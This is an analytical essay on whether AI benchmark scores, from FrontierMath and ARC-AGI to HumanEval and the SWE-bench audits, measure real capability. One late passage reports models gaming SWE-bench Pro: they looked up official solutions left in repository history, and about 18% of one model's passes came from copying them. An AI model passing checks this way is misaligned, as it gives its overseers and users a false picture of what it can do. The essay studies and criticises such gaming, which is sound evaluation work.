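The many AI proofs in 2026 provide a way to check benchmark results against work outside the benchmarks. djbinder writes that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

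A list of successes doesn't show how often a model succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and leave out failures. Willison (2026) raised the same point about ten results that OpenAI published in August. OpenAI's much larger release in October did include the number of problems tried. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all those it tried. It later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

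Mathematicians who knew the problems were impressed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems, and calls the solutions deeply creative. The model had found new uses for a known method, which is a large part of what research mathematicians do.

Compared with this record, FrontierMath understated what the best systems could do in the first half of 2026. When OpenAI announced its result on distances between points on 20 May, the highest Tier 4 score was about 48%, on a version full of errors. Scores on the corrected benchmark reached the ceiling by September, so it could no longer measure progress. AIME had overstated ability a year earlier, when models scored highly but wrote very poor proofs.

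Astra's 98% on Tier 4 is also compatible with its 3% on the Erdős problems. Tier 4 consists of short research projects whose authors already knew how to solve them, while nobody who had tried Bloom's problems had solved them. The 98% is good evidence that Astra can do the first kind of work, but much weaker evidence about the second. It also doesn't carry over fully to other fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* combined results from many tests and found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

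## ARC-AGI: puzzles meant to test learning of new tasks

A model that leads in mathematics and trails in software engineering may simply have had more training in mathematics. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that every test of skill at a particular task has this problem. Skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so developers with enough training data can make a system as skilled at a task as they like. A program that plays superb chess may still be unable to learn draughts.

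Chollet proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *ARCLE* (2024), a paper on training programs to solve Chollet's puzzles, explains the formula. In simplified form, it averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already seen. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a new game to the same standard, the one that needed 50 practice games is more intelligent than the one that needed 5 million.

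Nobody can work out these quantities for a modern language model. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, says its author had never heard of anyone measuring generalisation. The benchmark Chollet published with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), reports only the share of puzzles solved. It relies on its design to limit prior knowledge and experience. The puzzles use only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, each has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples.

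### One puzzle

The puzzle below is an illustration, not an item from the benchmark. Each digit stands for a colour, with 0 for an empty cell and 5 for grey.

| Example 1 input | Example 1 output | Example 2 input | Example 2 output | Test input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 6 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 |
| 0 0 5 | 0 2 5 | 5 0 0 | 5 0 0 | 0 5 0 | 0 5 6 |

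Example 1 fits the rule "move the coloured cell to the bottom row", but example 2 does not. Example 2 fits "move it down one row", which fails on example 1. Both fit the rule that coloured cells fall until they land on a grey cell or the floor. The solver must then apply this rule to a grid with two falling cells, which neither example had.

An answer counts only if every cell is correct, so a nine-cell grid with eight cells right scores zero. Random guesses almost never work, because ten colours can fill nine cells in a billion ways, and puzzle grids can be as large as 30 by 30.

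### Hidden puzzles and cost limits

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, divides the puzzles into three sets. Anyone can train on the public set. The foundation tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which requires sending the puzzles, but not the answers, to the model company's computers. It keeps a fully private set for contests on the website Kaggle, where entries run without internet access and so can't query a commercial model.

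Cost limits discourage brute force, since a program that tries millions of rules may find the right one without much insight. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows Kaggle entries $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. It shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although ARC Prize has published results for GPT-6 Astra that cost over $40,000.

### Versions 1 and 2

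The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. According to the foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by continuing to train on each puzzle's examples during the test. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize estimated the cost at about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%. ARC Prize later revised its cost estimates sharply upwards. o3 had roughly matched human accuracy, but it was far less efficient than people, who take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

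ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. The foundation often describes it as 100% solvable by humans. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and that each puzzle in the final selection had at least two solvers. A typical person would score well below 100%. If eight people each have an even chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is more than 96%.

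The 2025 contest winner, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the next year with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. These systems are much more elaborate than a language model on its own. In one highly placed entry, described by Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, several copies of an open-weight Qwen model write and test programs for each puzzle, while another agent revises their answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

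### Version 3 and a fall to 0.37%

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. People can solve all the games, most within a few minutes.

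The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, and does not count thinking between moves. This is closer to Chollet's definition than the share of puzzles solved is, because actions are a form of experience and the score penalises a model for using too many.

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. Paul's 2026 workshop paper, *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, cites a fall from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and argues that a high score can reliably rank models without being valid evidence of a capability. The fall shows that success on static puzzles didn't carry over to the games. Its size is less informative, because 84.6% is a share of puzzles and 0.37% is a measure of efficiency. A model gets little credit for finishing a level if it takes far more moves than a person.

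The harness also held scores down. In July The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% "scandalous". Later that month OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the official harness. OpenAI enabled one setting that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and another that condensed the record when it grew too long. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

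ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter at the same reasoning setting. The adapter run was also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098. At a lower reasoning setting, Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter.

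Recent percentages from ARC Prize's *Results* are below, with the standard-harness scores that Faisal gives.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, main listing | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 | – |
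| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 in the main listing but trails it with the standard harness. A common harness seems fairer for comparing models, but a person playing one of these games remembers their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter result is probably better evidence of whether a model can learn a new game at all.

The last two rows illustrate Paul's point more convincingly than the fall to 0.37%. Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are level on version 1 and about two points apart on version 2, but 70 points apart on version 3. The harness may account for some of this gap, but it could hardly have been predicted from the models' scores on the static puzzles.

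### How a new kind of puzzle becomes familiar

Secret test puzzles can still be familiar to a model if developers can produce millions like them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one way to do this, in which a model writes new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this covers the range of possible puzzles so densely that a hidden one is likely to resemble something from training. NVIDIA's winning entry in 2025 openly used synthetic puzzles, and *ARC-GEN* (2025) presents a program for generating them.

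The foundation believes that training of this kind, deliberate or not, has raised leading models' scores on versions 1 and 2. Its published evidence is a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles, which had been public since 2019, but it doesn't show how many of the model's correct answers depended on having seen them.

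Training on the public set is easier still, and the rules allow it. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch only on the puzzles, including the examples (but not the answers) from the test puzzles. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, the model scored 44% on version 1's public test puzzles and 7% on version 2's. Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

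Developers can also supply the knowledge themselves. The 2020 winning program searched through combinations of operations hand-written for these puzzles, so the programmers had done much of the abstraction.

All these methods increase the prior knowledge or experience in Chollet's ratio, but the share of puzzles solved doesn't reflect that increase. Vakde's model does use very little data, which Chollet wanted to reward, but it can only solve ARC puzzles. A model can therefore score 44% without any general capability.

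For version 3, the foundation concluded that hidden items need to differ in kind from the public ones. It published only 25 of the 135 games. According to ARC Prize, one contestant found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly. This suggests that the separation had some effect, but separating the games can't stop a company from building thousands of its own with unexplained rules.

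### Do rising scores confirm the design?

ARC Prize considers the benchmark's history a success. Scores on version 1 barely rose during five years of growth in models and training data, then jumped when models began to reason at length. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that version 1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint this change. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also attributes the saturation of versions 1 and 2 to real advances in capability.

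The same outlet had earlier published the opposite interpretation in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). It reported that the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on version 2's public puzzles by adjusting the prompts and code around GPT-5.2. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge objected more sharply that if companies reach 100% by building large collections of similar games, they have accumulated experience, when the test was supposed to measure what a system does without such experience.

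These positions are more compatible than they appear. The jump in late 2024 is good evidence that the puzzles detected a new ability, since years of larger models and more data had not produced a similar one. But later gains could come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. Nobody outside the companies knows how much ARC-like material a given model has trained on, so a score of 95% doesn't show how efficiently the model learns new tasks. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes testing instead whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related tasks.

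The foundation's position is also hard to refute. It says the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and it replaces each version as models catch up. It can then count high scores on an old version as progress that the benchmark detected, and low scores on a new one as proof that the gap remains. The position would be easier to refute if the foundation predicted how soon each new version would be solved, and by what kind of system.

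### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test learning more directly. A model repeatedly plays *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game, and can take notes. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported almost no improvement by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an expert's score of 20 objectives.

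The models were failing at basic tactics. "Fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than 8 rounds. They tried few different decks, and even a written strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

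Newer models scored much higher, but this could be because they started out stronger rather than because they learned more. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* therefore describes a second measure, which is a model's better result from the last two of ten playthroughs minus its better result from a separate run of only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and two or three for other leading models. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, then named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

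The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch can't make a person start afresh, so it subtracts each person's results in their first two playthroughs from those in their last two. The 13 people who finished knew that the early games wouldn't count, so they may have held back in them and appeared to learn more than they did, although Epoch saw no sign of this.

Epoch also banned one overpowered card from the game. GPT-6 Astra had exploited it to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising that researcher's work. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch called the tactic legitimate, but it wanted to measure broad learning of the game rather than the discovery of a single trick. Tests on several other strong models showed no significant effect from the ban, so older scores are probably still comparable.

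The July result accurately described three models in one harness, and Epoch warned that a better set-up might produce more learning. But its title made a claim about AI in general, which held for only a few months. The scores were low partly because Epoch had looked for a game at which AI systems started out weak. Humanity's Last Exam had the same bias because it removed questions that models could answer. First results of this kind can identify a weakness in the models of the day, but they are poor evidence that the weakness will last. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027, and the first scores on it will probably be low too.

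## HumanEval and SWE-bench: code judged by running tests

An ARC puzzle has only one correct grid, but a programming task has countless correct solutions, so comparing an answer with a reference solution doesn't work for code. Coding benchmarks instead run the program and test what it does. Faulty code passes if no test exposes the fault, and correct code fails if a test requires something the task didn't mention. HumanEval's tests were mostly too lenient. SWE-bench, which replaced it as the standard coding benchmark, has had both problems.

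### HumanEval and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Each problem gives a function's name and a description in plain English, and the model writes the function. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex's training data included much of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the model gets credit only if its function passes all of them.

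Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one working solution for 70.2%. These are pass@k scores, which measure the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one:

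pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. If 3 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain no correct attempt. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The benchmark's score is the average pass@k over all problems.

Chen and colleagues show that treating 3 out of 10 as the model's true success rate, and so calculating pass@5 as 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, gives a biased estimate. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, so its true pass@5 is 0.832. The number of successes will vary from one sample of ten attempts to another. Over many samples, the formula's estimates average 0.832, while those from the simpler calculation average only about 0.76.

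A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 attempts works. A later version of Codex produced at least one working solution in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues kept only the attempt with the highest model confidence, the score was 44.5%. Pass@1 is therefore the more relevant score for a programmer who wants one answer and has no tests to check it with.

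### More tests and newer problems

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found that many wrong programs passed HumanEval's tests. One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the common elements but then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The lists in HumanEval's tests were too simple to expose the mistake.

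The EvalPlus software uses ChatGPT to write about 30 difficult inputs per problem, then makes about a thousand more by small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs the model's code and the reference solution on every input and compares the results. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as HumanEval.

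GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% because the new tests caught errors in 20 of the 145 solutions that the old tests had accepted. A selection of only 16 tests per problem still caught 17 of the 20. The original tests were therefore weak mainly because they missed the cases that expose errors, not because there were too few tests.

Liu and colleagues also emphasise that rankings changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval but outscored it on HumanEval+. However, WizardCoder's new lead of 1.2 points amounts to two of the 164 problems and could easily be chance. The general fall in scores is much better established than the new ranking.

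Comparing outputs works only if the reference solution is right, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were wrong or too slow. One was supposed to check whether a date was valid, but it rejected 31 December because the programmer had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests had revealed this error. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions for HumanEval+, which researchers still use. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, uses it to study how instructions about format, persona and urgency affect code.

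More tests don't help if a model has already seen the problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so that researchers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. The paper covers 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the website LeetCode, but almost none of those from September 2023, the month the model was released.

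DeepSeek had probably trained on old LeetCode problems. Harder problems in September are an unlikely explanation for its fall, because models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 had no comparable fall over the same months. DeepSeek's results on problems from another site, AtCoder, also stayed fairly steady. The size of the effect is uncertain, because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month.

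Jain and colleagues also compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-tuned model got 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the LiveCodeBench problems. Closed commercial models and models without instruction tuning scored about the same on both, so the difficulty of contest problems probably doesn't explain such gaps. The large gaps were mostly among open models that had received extra training, which suggests that this training had concentrated on short exercises like HumanEval's.

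### From a bug report to a benchmark item

HumanEval and LiveCodeBench ask for short, self-contained programs, but programmers spend much of their time changing existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from that kind of work. On GitHub, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer with a solution submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

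Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. For each one, they restored the code to its state before the change, added the new tests and ran them. They then applied the rest of the change and ran the tests again. A pull request became an item only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second, which left 2,294 items.

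The model gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Its change succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The failing tests check that the model has fixed the problem, and the others check that it hasn't broken anything else. In one case, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any correct fix passes.

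Claude 2 had the best SWE-bench score in 2023, at 1.96%. The harness made the task harder than it is for a programmer, because the model saw only the files that a simple search program retrieved and had to write its change without running any code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the real developers had edited, it solved 4.8%. Later harnesses let models explore the project and run programs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's score on a 300-item subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

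### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified items

Developers write tests to check their own changes, so a different but valid change may fail them. In one SWE-bench issue, a setting called "copy" in the machine-learning library scikit-learn has no effect. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on. A model that sees only the issue would have almost no chance of passing.

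To remove such items, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen items in 2024. Three developers rated each item on how clear the issue was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded an item if even one reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. Reviewers had flagged 61.1% of the 1,699 for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, some for both.

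About 540 items remained. OpenAI kept as many of the most time-consuming ones as it could and chose the rest at random to make a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. The set is still fairly easy. The reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than 15 minutes for each of 196 items and more than an hour for each of only 45.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because Verified has a larger share of easy items. But scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed items that no model could pass.

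### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the items were responsible for the small gain. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the items, even though three developers had already approved each one.

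In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict about how the solution was written. One of these items concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs and comes with the code checker pylint. The task is to make the diagrams include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer's solution added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails because the tests can't start.

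In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs in the same function. The SWE-bench description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other kinds of flaws.

OpenAI also tested for contamination, using a more aggressive version of the completion tests used on maths benchmarks. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different developers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each item, varying the approach over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of at least some items. Given only an item's identification number, Gemini produced the description and the exact code change. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

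GPT-5 had access to the correct solutions and might have leaked hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the items or their solutions. OpenAI did not publish the number of items affected, so the results don't show how much contamination raised any model's score.

### A ceiling of 84% and a score of 93.9%

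The audit found flaws in 82 of 138 items (59.4%). If all 82 were impossible for a model that hadn't seen the answers, such a model could score at most 83.6% (418 of 500). OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 items, but o3 had solved those consistently, so they were at least possible to pass.

Paul cites a later score of 93.9% on Verified and 77.8% on the newer SWE-bench Pro. The model was probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, since LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists the same Pro score for it. A model that scores 93.9% on Verified fails only about 30 items. Even if all of those were flawed, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed items.

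Many of the flawed items may be solvable. OpenAI described them as extremely difficult or impossible, and an item could enter the audit even if o3 solved it in some of its 64 runs. A strong model might study how a project names its functions and guess the name `get_annotation`, or notice and fix the two other bugs in the SymPy function. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the items have errors, which would put the highest achievable score between 90% and 95%.

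Memory is the other likely explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a setting called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know this too, but that kind of knowledge doesn't help with a bug nobody has fixed yet.

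The harness can also expose the answer to the model. A project's files normally include a record of every change, and if the benchmark's copy includes changes made after the issue, the model can look up the solution. Epoch AI deletes this later history and blocks internet access. It also leaves out 16 items that don't run reliably on its computers, and some developers leave out items of their own choosing. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 items can't explain a score of 93.9%, because even if all of them were flawed, the ceiling would rise only to about 86%.

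Nobody has published enough detail to show how much each explanation contributed. Separate scores on the 82 flawed items and the other 418 would help. Without them, the last 10 points of a Verified score are poor evidence of programming ability. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI had built this benchmark to be harder and less exposed to contamination (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). It has 1,865 items from 41 projects in several programming languages. Of the items, 731 are public, 858 are kept private by Scale to check for overfitting, and 276 come from code that Scale bought from start-ups. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines in about four files, whereas nearly a third of those in Verified change only one or two lines.

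The open-source projects in SWE-bench Pro have licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on them. The licences don't technically prevent training, but they may have had some effect. When OpenAI questioned models, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination on Pro than on Verified, and no model recited a complete solution.

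Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent problems like the one with get_annotation by having people rewrite each description and add a list of requirements, including the names of any functions the tests expect. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public items with this help and only 8.4% without it, so most of its successes depended on information that the original issue might not have contained. Pro therefore mainly tests how well a model carries out a detailed specification, and is a weaker test of how well it works out what a user wants.

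The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, partly because the limits on each run were loosened. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% at a medium reasoning setting, with at most 50 steps and $2 of computing per item. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists later runs with up to 250 steps and no cost limit, and these changes alone more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4's score. The table below also includes results from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reran several models.

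| Model | Harness | Score on public set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent, 50 steps, $2 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent, 250 steps, no cost limit | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, run by CAIS | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's own figure | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own figure | 53.4 |

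GPT-5.4 is about 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in the developers' own figures, but about 6 points behind in Terminus-2, a harness that gives every model the same plain command line. GPT models are probably better at using Codex, which is OpenAI's own coding software. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them in the software it plans to use.

Results on the start-up code give some idea of how much familiarity with public projects helps models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the start-up set, and GPT-5 at the medium setting scored 23.3% and 14.9%. Scale AI interprets the difference as a sign that the start-up set is harder, which may be right. The models may also have had an advantage on public projects they had seen in training, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

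### The second audit and the retraction

Within a day of OpenAI recommending Pro, an independent auditor who had checked 100 randomly chosen items warned developers not to switch to it. The most common problem was that the tests were too lenient. In one item, the model must add a way to register without an email address to the forum software NodeBB, but the tests always supply one, so they never check the new feature.

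Some tests pass only if the code contains a mistake. An item from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, includes an operator that should be true when a value is not in a list. The project's developers accidentally made it do the opposite and fixed it later, but the benchmark copied the tests from before the fix, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

OpenAI then audited the public set itself, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 items. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set). In a parallel review with five engineers per item, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

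The true share could be higher, because nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 items that the filter had passed. It also depends on what counts as broken. Some flaws are clear-cut. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one in which the instructions call for one space and the hidden test expects two. Other flaws require judging what a competent programmer could have inferred.

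OpenAI has a stake in these benchmarks because it competes on them with other companies, and Anthropic's models had led Verified for most of its history. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI had created one of the benchmarks it criticised and endorsed the other, and outside reviewers had already found similar flaws in Pro. There is little reason to doubt that the flaws are real, although another organisation might have used a different threshold and reported a different percentage.

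### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the items are broken

A score of 80.3% on 731 items means about 587 passes. If 249 items are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model that solved every sound item must also have passed 105 of the broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken items, it must have passed 56.

Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since an item also counts as broken if its tests accept an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 items), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agents' review. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of its passes would have to be on items with other flaws. It could have passed those by guessing what the tests expected, or by remembering or looking up the real solution.

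Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models looked up the official solution. The copies of the projects they worked on still contained the later history, which included it. VentureBeat reports that an audit by Datacurve, a start-up with a competing benchmark, found that about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes came from copying the solution, while GPT-5.5 never copied it. CAIS had already hidden the history and blocked GitHub for its own runs.

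Datacurve also estimated how often Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict. It ran ten model configurations three times on 30 random items and had a language model judge every result. VentureBeat reports error rates of 8.5% for accepting wrong solutions and 24% for rejecting correct ones, and says about a third of all verdicts were wrong. These figures are consistent only if both rates are shares of all attempts, in which case the models' true solve rate was about 15 percentage points higher than their scores showed.

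These flaws affect some models more than others. Overly strict tests lower the score of a model that solves problems in unusual ways, while an exposed repository history raises the score of one that searches it. A flawed benchmark can therefore rank two models in the wrong order even if its average score is about right. Paul notes that rankings stayed the same between Verified and Pro. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the two benchmarks use the same method and share many of its flaws.

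### Would maintainers merge the code?

Even perfect tests check only whether a program behaves correctly, while maintainers also care whether other people can read the code and build on it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI. The models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025).

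The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change they reviewed. They also received 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this rate as a measure of how inconsistent the maintainers were, and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

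After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the automatic tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a developer could often fix quickly. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, so Verified's tests are sometimes too lenient as well as too strict.

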